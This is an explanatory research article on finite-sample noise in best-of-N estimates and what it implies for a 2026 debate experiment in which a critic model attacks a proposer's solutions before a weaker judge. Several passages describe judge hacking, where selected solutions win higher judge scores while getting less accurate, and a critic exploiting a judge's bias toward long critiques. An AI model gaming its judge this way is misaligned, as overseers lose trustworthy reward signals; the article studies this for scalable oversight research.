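# Finite-sample noise in best-of-N selection, and what it does to claims that critics help

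## The experiment that raised the problem

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing its weights. The model generates N answers to the same question, a judge (usually another model) scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. Because the weights don't change, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chat models, treats the method as a sampling technique rather than as training.

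Researchers also use best-of-N selection as a substitute for training. Keeping the answers a judge rates highly shifts a model's output in roughly the same direction as training against that judge would, and it takes far less compute. To study many strengths of selection at once, researchers draw a fixed pool of answers for each question and calculate which ones selection would have kept at each strength. As selection gets stronger, fewer answers in the pool determine the result, so the estimate gets noisier. Because of this noise, a July 2026 study of AI debate could not establish whether optimizing the critic, one of the debaters, helps.

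### Debate as a training method

Developers train language models partly on judgements of their output, which works only if the judge can tell good output from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, starts from the worry that humans may lose this ability once AI systems match or exceed them on a wide range of tasks. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second, equally capable system points out the flaws in the first one's output and the judge decides after hearing both.

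Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The agents learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other, with winning as the reward. After training, the user can ask a question and take the answer without running a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Where this holds, dishonest answers lose and training removes them. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

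Several recent experiments use an asymmetric form of debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, a second, the critic, argues that it is wrong, and a weaker model judges. The judge is deliberately weaker because it represents the humans or older models that will have to supervise stronger ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the reward most clearly, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They ask the judge eight times, give the proposer the share of votes in its favour and give the critic the rest, so six votes out of eight earn the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stays fixed during training. The tasks are mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers use only to measure the effects of training, not to reward the debaters.

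### Selecting instead of training

The obvious way to run such a game is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights towards higher reward. But it takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and debate took more training steps to reach its peak than their single-player baseline. They also had to cap the length of critiques, because in preliminary runs the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long ones. When a run like that fails, it is hard to tell whether the debate format was bad or the settings were wrong.

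In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin, Aristizabal and colleagues (2026) sample from existing models instead of training them, and compute what selection would do to the output. This lets them increase the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately, and use a commercial frontier model without training it. The study is the first output of the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, part of a London research group of eight. According to Arcadia Impact's *learnings from starting an ai safety research team*, the group works closely with the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

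The main evidence that selection is a fair substitute for reinforcement learning comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which pushed models towards a high score from an imperfect scoring model and tracked the score from a better one. The relation between the two scores looked similar under reinforcement learning and under best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds theoretical support by reviewing proofs that best-of-N approaches, in the limit, the solution of reinforcement learning with a constraint on drifting from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. For the best of n samples it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 2.0 for n = 20, so doubling the number of samples raises the limit by only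 about 0.6. Gould and colleagues concede that best-of-N is a mild optimizer.

The evidence for debate is weaker than this suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied one model against one fixed scorer, and Gould and colleagues call the correspondence between selection and training subtle when there are two players. Selection also works on each question separately, so it cannot show a model learning a trick that fools the judge everywhere. Gould and colleagues claim that success under selection is necessary, though not sufficient, for success in training. "Necessary" seems the weaker part of that claim, because training can reach arguments that the original model would almost never produce and that a pool of fifty samples is unlikely to contain.

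### The tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

For each question, the debater model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, in which the proposer defends its work. The pool sizes are therefore N = 50, M = 50 and R = 20. The full tree holds 50 solutions, 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals, or 52,550 model calls. Gould and colleagues report 52,500 calls and a cost of about $500 per question, plus about $3 for the judge. Each call costs roughly a cent, and rebuttals make up 95% of the calls. At this price, 28 questions cost about $14,000, which partly explains why the experiment used only 28.

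The main debater is Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning mode switched off to save money. Under its prompt, the critic must argue that the solution is wrong and may not concede. Gould and colleagues observe that, because the critic can't reason before it answers, it often raises several supposed flaws that turn out not to be flaws before it settles on a real one, and by then the judge has reason to distrust it.

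The main judge is Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model with open weights. It reads the question, the solution and whatever debate has taken place, and answers "yes" (the solution is correct) or "no". Gould and colleagues do not use the word itself but the probabilities behind it:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Selection needs a fine-grained score like this because, with five plain votes per debate, many solutions would tie at five out of five. For comparison, Gould and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b as judges.

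The 28 questions come from three collections in which a computer can check the answer. Ten are competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where a solution counts as correct if it passes all hidden tests. miniF2F-LEAN consists of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean 4, whose checker accepts or rejects each proof. ARC-AGI-1 consists of grid puzzles, where every cell of the output must be right.

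Gould and colleagues wanted questions with room for improvement, so they kept those on which Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy above 0.05 and at most 0.6 over eight attempts, which means one to four successes. This filter is coarse, since a question that the model solves 70% of the time would still pass it about one time in five. To check their choice, they also drew 30 questions at random from those that the model solved at least once, but not always, in 50 attempts.

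Selection then starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. In the version without rebuttals, the critic selects first because a solution's value depends on the critic's reply. For each solution, Bo(m) draws m of its critiques and keeps the one that leaves the judge's score lowest. The expected score under this rule is the solution's value. The proposer's Bo(n) then draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. Rebuttals add a layer at the bottom, where the proposer picks the rebuttals that raise the score most. The calculation doesn't simulate these draws, because each sample's chance of being selected follows from its rank in the pool.

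The write-up is slightly inconsistent about the size of N. The methods section gives Bo(10) "in all cases", but several figures show the proposer from Bo(1) to Bo(20). The optimized critic in the main comparisons is Bo(10).

### Adding a critic and optimizing a critic

The effect of adding a critic is easily confused with the effect of optimizing one. A(n) is the accuracy of a Bo(n) proposer when the judge sees only the solution, and A(n, m) is its accuracy against a Bo(m) critic, which selects the most damaging of m critiques. Adding a critic changes accuracy by A(n, 1) − A(n). Optimizing that critic changes it by a further A(n, m) − A(n, 1), the critic uplift.

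The unoptimized critic in this comparison is a serious baseline. Its prompt already makes it adversarial. Bo(1) favours no critique over another, so a solution's value under it is the average of the judge's scores over all 50 critiques. An optimized critic has to beat that average, rather than the score from a single critique picked at random.

The second question matters because, if a prompted critic works as well as an optimized one, a developer can train the proposer against a fixed opponent and avoid training two players at once. That result would also be awkward for the theory. Irving and colleagues compare a two-move debate to the logical formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that there is a solution x to question q that the judge H accepts whatever the critique y. The ∀ requires an opponent who finds the best critique, and optimizing the critic is a finite, practical way to look for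 it.

### Why the measure is proposer accuracy

Many earlier studies tested whether debate makes the judge more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters and then tested judges on reading comprehension. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, left the debaters untrained and asked when a critic helps the judge. These measures are sensible if the goal is an accurate verdict. Debate training aims to produce a good proposer and uses the judge only as a source of reward, so Gould and colleagues measure proposer accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is correct.

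A judge can do well on either of the two measures and badly on the other. If a judge halves every score it should give, no score exceeds 0.5, so reading the scores as verdicts means rejecting every solution, including the correct ones. The ranking doesn't change, though, so selection still picks the same solution. If a judge is instead right about 49 solutions out of 50 but gives its highest score to the one it gets wrong, its accuracy is 98%, but strong selection will return the wrong solution nearly every time.

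Gould and colleagues also track the win rate, which is the average probability the judge assigns to the proposer's solution being correct. Because the proposer is trying to raise this number, a rise alone is weak evidence that its solutions have improved. If the win rate rises but accuracy does not, the proposer has become better at getting high scores from the judge without improving at the task, which is called judge hacking.

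### One question, worked through

As an invented example, a question has four solutions, each with two critiques. Solutions A and C are correct, B and D are wrong, and both players select the best of two.

| Solution | Correct? | Judge's score, no critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Value, Bo(1) critic | Value, Bo(2) critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
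| B | no | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | yes | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| D | no | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The Bo(1) value is the average of the two scores. For the Bo(2) value, the critic draws twice with replacement and keeps the more damaging of the two draws. Both draws land on the less damaging critique a quarter of the time, so Solution B's Bo(2) value is ¾ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.90 = 0.60.

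The proposer now draws two of the four solutions, again with replacement, and keeps the one with the higher value. The top-ranked solution wins with probability 7/16, the next with 5/16, then 3/16 and 1/16. With no critic, the order is B, D, A, C, and accuracy, the chance of keeping a correct solution, is 3/16 + 1/16, or 25%. The unoptimized critic shows that D is wrong, which changes the order to B, A, C, D and raises accuracy to 50%. The optimized critic relies on the one critique that lowers B's value, so A moves to the top and accuracy reaches 62.5%. Adding the critic raises accuracy by 25 percentage points here, and optimizing it adds another 12.5, while the win rate falls from 0.82 to 0.61 and then to 0.55.

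That entire 12.5-point uplift comes from A overtaking B by a thin margin. If the judge had scored A at 0.55 instead of 0.60 after the second critique, A's value would have been 0.5875, B would have stayed ahead, and the uplift would have been zero.

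## How best-of-n is estimated from a fixed pool, and why the estimate gets noisier

In the worked example, Bo(2) kept the top solution with probability 7/16 and the next three with probabilities 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The formula for these probabilities works for a pool of any size, and we can also use it to see why the estimate gets noisier as selection gets stronger.

Rank the N solutions in a pool by value, with rank 1 for the worst and rank N for the best. The estimated proposer accuracy at Bo(n) is then a weighted average:

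accuracy = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

Here yᵢ is 1 if the solution of rank i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and wᵢ is the probability that Bo(n) keeps that solution. The judge's scores matter only because they set the order. Raising n only moves weight from the bottom of the pool to the top, while the order and the labels stay the same.

### The weight of each rank

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment define Bo(n) as n draws with replacement, so the same solution can come up twice. The best of the n draws has rank i or lower only if every draw does. A single draw does with probability i/N, and n independent draws all do with probability (i/N)^n. Subtracting the probability that every draw falls below rank i leaves the probability that the best one has exactly that rank:

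wᵢ = (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n

With N = 4 and n = 2, the top solution has a weight of 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, as before. In a pool of 50, its weight is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 2% at n = 1, 18% at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20. The bottom half of the pool has a combined weight of 0.5^n, which is below 0.1% at n = 10.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives the probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer as (P + π)^n − P^n, where π is the model's probability of generating that answer and P is its probability of generating one with a lower reward. Setting π = 1/N and P = (i − 1)/N gives the weight above. The formula for drawing with replacement would therefore be exact if the model could generate only the 50 sampled solutions, each with equal probability.

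That is slightly wrong, because draws from a small pool repeat far more often than solutions do when a model writes long programs. Ten draws from a pool of 50 contain 9.1 different solutions on average, and twenty draws contain only 16.6. Bo(20) from such a pool is therefore somewhat weaker than Bo(20) from twenty fresh solutions.

### Counting subsets instead

The alternative is to draw n different solutions. A pool of N solutions has C(N, n) subsets of size n, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of N. The solution of rank i is the best in a subset if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 solutions below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets, so the weight is

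wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

and it is zero for the n − 1 lowest ranks, which can never win. This version appears in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. There, one reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) picks the best of n answers, and a separately trained reward model scores the pick. Gould and colleagues' set-up has the same structure, with the judge doing the picking and hidden tests or a proof checker doing the scoring. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI explains the estimator as a way to consider every possible subset at once. The weights add up to 1, as they must, since every subset has exactly one winner.

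The worked example has six pairs of solutions. The top solution wins three, the next wins two, the third wins one and the bottom one wins none. Counting these pairs, accuracy would be 17% with no critic, 50% with the unoptimized critic and 67% with the optimized one, compared with 25%, 50% and 62.5% when drawing with replacement. The two rules differ less in a pool of 50. The top solution wins n/N of the subsets, which is 20% at n = 10 and 40% at n = 20, compared with 18% and 33% when drawing with replacement.

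Counting subsets gives an unbiased estimate because each subset of n different solutions is a fair sample of n solutions from the model. Averaged over many pools, the estimate equals the accuracy of best-of-n on fresh samples. A result in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which works with pools of 960 responses, illustrates the difference between the two rules. If the rank of the kept response is divided by the pool size plus one, the average is exactly n/(n + 1) when the draws are all different, whatever the size of the pool. For n = 10, that average is 0.909. Drawing with replacement from a pool of 50 gives 0.901, which fresh sampling would reach with n at about 9. For n = 20, drawing with replacement from the same pool gives 0.943, which corresponds to an n of about 16.5.

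Researchers who tune machine-learning systems had earlier used the same two formulas to estimate, from B finished training runs, how good the best run would have been with a smaller budget. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) trace the version with replacement to a 2019 paper by Dodge and others. They trace the unbiased version to a 2020 paper by Tang and others, which showed that the earlier version was biased. They derive both by counting, and find in simulations that the unbiased version is noisier.

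Gould and colleagues say they follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but that paper used the subset version from *WebGPT*. The choice hardly matters for a pool of 50 and n up to 10. The figures below use draws with replacement unless noted otherwise.

When candidates have tied scores, Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, average the weights within each tied group. Otherwise the winner would depend on the order in which a program stored the candidates. Ties matter mainly in a side experiment where Gould and colleagues let the judge reason before answering and used eight votes in place of its probabilities. If 12 of 50 solutions got all eight votes, each would have a weight of about 8% at n = 20, whereas a single top solution would have 33%. The estimate would be less noisy, but only because the votes would not distinguish between the best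 solutions.

### One pool for every n

Bo(20) can be measured directly by generating twenty solutions, keeping the best, checking whether it is correct, and repeating. *WebGPT* describes this as very wasteful, because each repetition uses n answers that are not reused for other values of n. In the debate experiment, where each solution with its critiques and rebuttals costs about $10, one run of Bo(20) would cost about $200 and give a single right-or-wrong result.

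With a fixed pool, only the weights change with n, so one pool of 50 gives the whole curve from Bo(1) to Bo(20). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reuses a pool this way for all its intermediate values of n.

However, every point on the curve depends on the same few dozen labels. If the top-ranked solution in the pool happens to be wrong, the estimate is 18 points lower at n = 10 and 33 points lower at n = 20 than if that solution were right. The curve then bends down smoothly at its right end, just as it would if the proposer had started to produce wrong solutions that the judge scores highly.

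### Kinship with pass@k

Programmers of language models know the subset formula in a simpler form. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, measured how often at least one of k programs passes a problem's tests. They called this pass@k. To estimate it they generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them, for k up to 100. With N for the size of the pool, n for the size of the subset and c for the number of correct programs, the estimate for one problem is

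pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no correct program. If the judge is perfect, best-of-n gives exactly the same result as the formula. A perfect judge ranks all c correct programs at the top, so any subset with a correct member has a correct winner, and the weights of the top c ranks add up to the formula. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they interpret pass@k as the best of k samples picked by an oracle that knows the tests.

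When solutions are drawn with replacement, the weights of the top c ranks add up to 1 − (1 − c/N)^n. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased. If 5 solutions out of 50 are correct, the shortcut gives 65% at n = 10, while counting subsets gives 69%.

pass@k is a ceiling for proposer accuracy, since no judge can select a correct solution from a sample that doesn't contain one. The distance between the ceiling and what a realistic selector achieves can be large. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, an oracle would have solved 77.5%, while picking the program to which the model itself gave the highest average log-probability solved 44.5%.

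*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator assumes independent samples from the model and a pool that is reasonably large relative to k. If n equals N, only one subset exists, and the estimate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the top-ranked solution is correct. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is useless as a measurement of one question. For smaller n, the effective sample size shows how close the estimate is to that extreme.

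### How many solutions the estimate really uses

Suppose that the solution of rank i is correct with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Its label yᵢ then has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and multiplying the label by wᵢ multiplies the variance by wᵢ². Because the labels are independent, the variances add up:

variance = Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If every rank has the same probability p of being correct, this becomes p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ². An ordinary average of K equally weighted solutions has variance p(1 − p)/K. The two are equal when

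K = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

which is the effective sample size. With equal weights of 1/N it is N, and if one solution has all the weight it is 1. The measure comes from survey research. Kish introduced it in 1965 for samples in which some respondents count for more than others, and *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes it as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample.

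For best-of-n, a short calculation gives a good approximation. The weight wᵢ is the increase in x^n as x goes from (i − 1)/N to i/N. If N is large compared with n, this is close to the slope of x^n times the length of the step, or (n/N)(i/N)^(n−1). Squaring these weights and replacing the sum by an integral gives

Σ wᵢ² ≈ (n²/N) ∫₀¹ x^(2n−2) dx = n² / (N(2n − 1))

The effective sample size is therefore about N(2n − 1)/n², or roughly 2N/n for larger n. At that point, doubling n roughly halves the number of solutions the estimate effectively uses.

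Kish's formula is known as a rough approximation, and in other fields it is one. In importance sampling, which reweights random samples to represent a different distribution, the weights depend on the samples themselves, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) sets out the series of approximations that the usual formula then needs. In best-of-n, the weights depend only on i, n and N, so they are known before the model generates any solutions. The formula still assumes what *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, calls "haphazard weights", meaning that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. For best-of-n, this means that a solution's rank is unrelated to whether it is correct. Any useful judge violates this assumption, and the violation matters a good deal.

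### From weights to standard errors

In the simplest example, the assumption holds exactly, and a solution at any rank has a 50% chance of being correct. The judge's ranking is therefore uninformative, and the true accuracy is 50% at every n. The figures below are for a pool of 50.

| n | Weight of the top solution | Effective sample size | Effective sample size, counting subsets | Standard error for one question |
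|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 50 | 7 points |
| 2 | 4% | 37.5 | 37.1 | 8 points |
| 5 | 10% | 18.0 | 17.3 | 12 points |
| 10 | 18% | 9.5 | 8.6 | 16 points |
| 20 | 33% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 23 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. It equals √(0.25 / effective sample size), so at n = 10 it is √(0.25 / 9.5), or about 16 points. The effective sample sizes in the third column are exact sums over the 50 weights, and the approximation N(2n − 1)/n² matches them to the decimal shown. Counting subsets concentrates the weight a little more and raises the standard error at n = 20 to 25 points.

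At Bo(20), then, fifty solutions with all their critiques and rebuttals give about as much information about accuracy on a question as five randomly chosen solutions would give about the unselected model's accuracy. Gould and colleagues note that the uncertainty grows along their curves, and say they use Bo(10) with pools of 50 because the estimates have low variance. The table shows that going from Bo(20) to Bo(10) roughly doubles the effective sample size and reduces the standard error by about 30%, but the error at Bo(10) is still more than twice that at Bo(1).

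These figures are for a single question. Averaging over ten independent questions of this kind would reduce the errors by a factor of about three, to 5 points at Bo(10) and 7 at Bo(20).

The noise depends on the ratio of N to n, so a much larger pool almost eliminates it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the subset estimator to 8,192 responses per prompt. At n = 20, that pool's effective sample size is about 800, compared with 4 or 5 for a pool of 50. But those responses are single answers scored by reward models, without a tree of critiques and rebuttals under each.

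A curve can look smooth even when the noise is large, because the estimates for different n share their labels and so their errors move together. In the illustration, the errors at n = 10 and n = 20 have a correlation of 0.94. This makes the difference between the two estimates more precise than either estimate alone, but its standard error is still 9 points for one question. Gould and colleagues note that some of their accuracy curves with a critic begin to bend down at high n, and suggest that this may be a sign of judge hacking. But even if the true accuracy were flat, noise could easily produce a drop of several points between Bo(10) and Bo(20) on one question, or of two or three points on an average of ten questions.

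### Where the noise shrinks again

The factor p(1 − p) can reduce the noise. It is 0.25 when half the solutions are correct, 0.09 when 90% are and about 0.01 when 99% are. If stronger selection picks from solutions that are nearly all correct, their labels hardly vary, so it matters less that the estimate depends on only a few of them.

A second invented pool of 50 solutions also has an average accuracy of 50%, but its judge is useful. Each solution in the bottom 40 ranks is correct with probability 40%, each in the next five is correct with probability 80%, and the top five are always correct.

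| n | True accuracy | Standard error, useful judge | Standard error, worthless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 89% | 5 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 97% | 2 points | 23 points |

The weights are the same in both cases, and so is the effective sample size of about 5 at n = 20. But 88% of the weight now falls on solutions that are certain to be correct, so they add nothing to the variance. If the judge's top five solutions are instead always wrong, and the other probabilities are also reversed, accuracy falls to 11% at n = 10 and 3% at n = 20, and these estimates have the same small errors.

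Stronger selection therefore means more noise in the weights, but not always in the result. The result gets noisier most reliably on questions where the solutions the judge ranks highest are a mix of right and wrong. Gould and colleagues found that, with rebuttals, optimizing the proposer brought accuracy close to saturation in two of the three task collections. The estimates there should be less noisy than the first table suggests, but a better critic also has little room to improve accuracy. The noise is close to its highest on questions where a better critic could still make a large difference.

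The variance formula also omits variation between pools, which can be large. It treats the probability of being correct at each rank as fixed, but a second pool from the same model might contain more good solutions than the first, or none. With a perfect judge, which ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, the number of correct solutions in the pool determines which ranks are correct, so the formula gives a variance of zero. Yet on a question that the model solves 5% of the time, a pool of 50 contains 2.5 correct solutions on average, and 8% of such pools contain none. At n = 10, a pool with no correct solutions gives an estimate of 0% and a pool with five gives 65%, while the true value is 40%. The standard error over many pools is 19 points, which is larger than with the worthless judge in the first illustration. The bias from drawing with replacement is only about 3 points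 here.

A pool reliably gives a low-noise estimate only if good solutions are common enough that nearly every pool has several at the top of the judge's ranking, or if the judge reliably ranks bad solutions above good ones. Estimates for hard questions with rare correct solutions remain noisy however good the judge is.

### Repeating the selection on the same pool

It may seem that a computer could remove this noise by brute force. Drawing ten solutions from a stored pool and keeping the best costs nothing, and a program can do it a million times. Shah and Li show why this doesn't help. If the program repeats the draw L times and averages the results, the variance has two parts:

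variance = variance of the exact pool average + (variance from resampling)/L

Increasing L shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from resampling. In the illustration with half the solutions correct, the variance at n = 10 is 0.026 + 0.224/L. The standard error is therefore 50 points with one draw, 22 with ten, and 17 with a hundred, and it approaches 16 as L grows further. The weight formulas give the result of infinitely many repetitions in one step, so more repetition cannot improve an estimate that uses them. The remaining error comes from which fifty solutions the model happened to write, and only new solutions or new questions can average it out.

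Repeated selections from one pool make the error bar too small if they are treated as independent experiments. A thousand selections treated this way would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, a tenth of the real one. Shah and Li insist that candidates and score calls from a single pool are no substitute for independent pools, and that researchers should resample whole units, each consisting of a prompt with its pool. Gould and colleagues avoid this mistake by computing confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by redrawing from the data. They redraw the questions, then each question's solutions, then each solution's critiques.

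### The same concentration among the critiques

The same happens to the pool of critiques, with the ranking reversed. Selection by a Bo(10) critic cuts the effective number of critiques per solution from 50 to 9.5, and the most damaging critique gets 18% of the weight. The rebuttal pool has only 20 rebuttals. At Bo(10), its effective sample size is 3.9, and the best rebuttal gets 40% of the weight.

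The noise depends on how far apart the judge's scores are, and they can be very far apart. For one incorrect program, Gould and colleagues print a critique that fails to find a counterexample and leaves the judge's score at 0.59, and another that finds one and lowers the score to 0.0. Suppose the critic finds the counterexample in one attempt out of fifty, a hypothetical rate, and the score is 0.59 whenever it fails. Then 36% of pools contain no successful critique, 37% contain exactly one and the rest contain more. Under the unoptimized critic, the solution's value is 0.59 with no success in the pool, 0.58 with one and 0.57 with two. Under the Bo(10) critic, the corresponding values are 0.59, 0.48 and 0.39. The Bo(10) critic lowers the value much more when the pool contains a successful critique, so its estimate depends heavily on how many the pool happens to contain.

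These values decide the ranking of the solutions, and choosing the highest of several noisy values favours those that are high by accident. Shah and Li measured the resulting error in simulated pools of 16 candidates with true means between 0 and 1. When they selected the best of four and judged the winner by the same scores, they overstated its mean by between 0.02 and 0.43, depending on the number of scores and their noise. The win rate can be inflated in the same way, because it comes from the same critiques and scores as the ranking. Proposer accuracy isn't, because the tests and proof checkers that decide correctness don't influence the selection. Ranking errors still affect it, because a wrong solution can rise to the top if its pool lacks the decisive critique. A single label at the top counts for at least 18% of the estimate.

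## The view that optimizing the critic adds little

The simplest reading of the debate experiment is that a prompted critic already provides nearly all the benefit of debate. Gould and colleagues read it this way in their opening summary, where they report a null result on self-play and write that debate's benefits "mostly reduce to optimizing against a fixed critique". They reached this conclusion by first measuring the effect of selection with the judge alone, then adding a critic and a rebuttal, and finally optimizing those two.

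### Selecting against the judge alone

With no critic, raising the proposer from Bo(1) to Bo(20) increased accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but reduced it on the LiveCodeBench programming problems. The win rate on LiveCodeBench rose while accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. The solutions the judge selected there were correct less often than solutions picked at random.

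Gould and colleagues don't explain why the puzzles behave differently, but the prompts may be one reason. For a puzzle, the judge receives the proposer's reasoning along with its grid, so it could in principle compare the stated rule with the puzzle's worked examples. The judge prompts for the other two tasks mention only the program or the proof.

These results also bear on whether best-of-N is strong enough to stand in for training. A sceptic could say that choosing among 50 samples is like a single step of reinforcement learning, which would hardly change a model. Gould and colleagues reply that the proposer's win rate moves by more than 20 points as n grows, far more than one training step would achieve, and that judge hacking is already visible at Bo(10) in some settings. This is a good answer for the proposer but doesn't settle the matter for the critic, because solutions can vary a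 lot in quality while the critiques of each solution are much alike.

### Adding a critic, then a rebuttal

An unoptimized critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and the Lean theorems. The lower win rate is unsurprising because the prompt forbids the critic to concede, so it attacks even correct solutions. Accuracy rose because the attacks hurt wrong solutions more than correct ones, which changed the judge's ranking.

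Letting the proposer rebut the critique raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate. Gould and colleagues list as a main finding that deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking, but on Lean the rebuttal seems to have brought some of the hacking back. The Lean rebuttal prompt instructs the proposer to give a lemma's actual name and signature if the critic claims the lemma doesn't exist. A judge that can't run the proof checker has to take such a statement largely on trust. This might explain the result, though nobody has tested it.

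*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a separate study of code, logic and mathematics with other models, found that debates worked just as well without rebuttals, stopping after the critic's opening speech. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this one tested whether debate improves the judge, and an earlier version of it let the critic agree with the proposer. Still, a rebuttal is a less dependable addition than a critic.

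### Selecting among the critiques

Replacing the Bo(1) critic with a Bo(10) critic had a negligible effect on proposer accuracy in all three task collections, as did optimizing the rebuttal. Gould and colleagues averaged the results of a Bo(10) proposer over three judges and found that adding a critic or a rebuttal could matter a great deal, but optimizing either one "makes essentially no difference".

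For LiveCodeBench, they also measured accuracy across a grid of proposer and critic optimization levels. They describe the effect of a stronger critic without rebuttals as noisy or negative. With rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help once the proposer was strongly optimized, but the sampling noise was too large to tell whether the gain was real.

There are good reasons to expect a small effect. The first is that only the order of the solutions matters, so a more damaging critic helps only when it moves a wrong solution from above a correct one to below it. A critic that has to attack every solution will often damage the correct ones too.

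The prompt also reduces how much selection can add. The LiveCodeBench critic has instructions to trace the program on small inputs and edge cases, pick the one to three strongest flaws, and give a concrete input on which the program fails if it can. A model that follows these instructions already searches for the best objection within a single critique. With a less demanding prompt, the average critique would be weaker and selection might add more, but Gould and colleagues didn't test how much their results depend on the prompts.

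A third reason is that the judge may be bad at checking critiques. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, in the pairings where debate failed, judges tended to summarize the critic's arguments instead of verifying them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try. Such a judge may lower its score after a confident but mistaken critique as readily as after a sound one. Selecting the critiques that lower its score most would then favor confidence as well as truth.

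A poor selection method also cannot easily explain the null result. According to Gould and colleagues, in earlier best-of-N work on debate, Khan and colleagues used a placeholder for one player's turn when optimizing the other's, and a 2024 study by Kenton and others had a language model pick the most persuasive argument. The new experiment instead selects critiques using the judge's own score of the actual solution and critique. If the pool contains a critique that would change the judge's decision, a strongly optimized critic will usually find it.

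### How stable the pattern is

Gould and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways, and each time optimizing the critic seemed to matter little.

| What they changed | What happened | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters: GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as well as Sonnet 4.6 | Similar effects of adding rounds | Same questions |
| Judges: DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b as well as Qwen3.6-35B | Similar effects of adding rounds | Same questions, solutions and critiques |
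| Questions: 30 drawn at random | Same general trends, with a larger gain from rebuttals on ARC-AGI-1 | Some questions leave little room for improvement |
| Proposer: more thinking tokens | Debate still ahead on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, behind on Lean | Tests the value of adding rounds, not of optimizing them |
| Judge: allowed to reason, on LiveCodeBench only | Little change, except higher accuracy with no critic | One judge, ten questions |

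To test the objection that debate helps only because the models write more text, Gould and colleagues generated new solutions with Sonnet 4.6, giving it a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Accuracy rose in all three collections, but in two of them the proposer still overfitted to the judge under selection. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than debate did, which they attribute to proofs depending heavily on long chains of reasoning.

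The budget in this check matches the length of one debate, but each solution's value under the unoptimized critic draws on 50 critiques, or on 1,000 exchanges with rebuttals. Debate therefore still used far more text per solution. The check shows that the gains on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 don't come simply from letting the proposer write as much as one debate contains, but it can't show that debate is the better use of a fixed budget.

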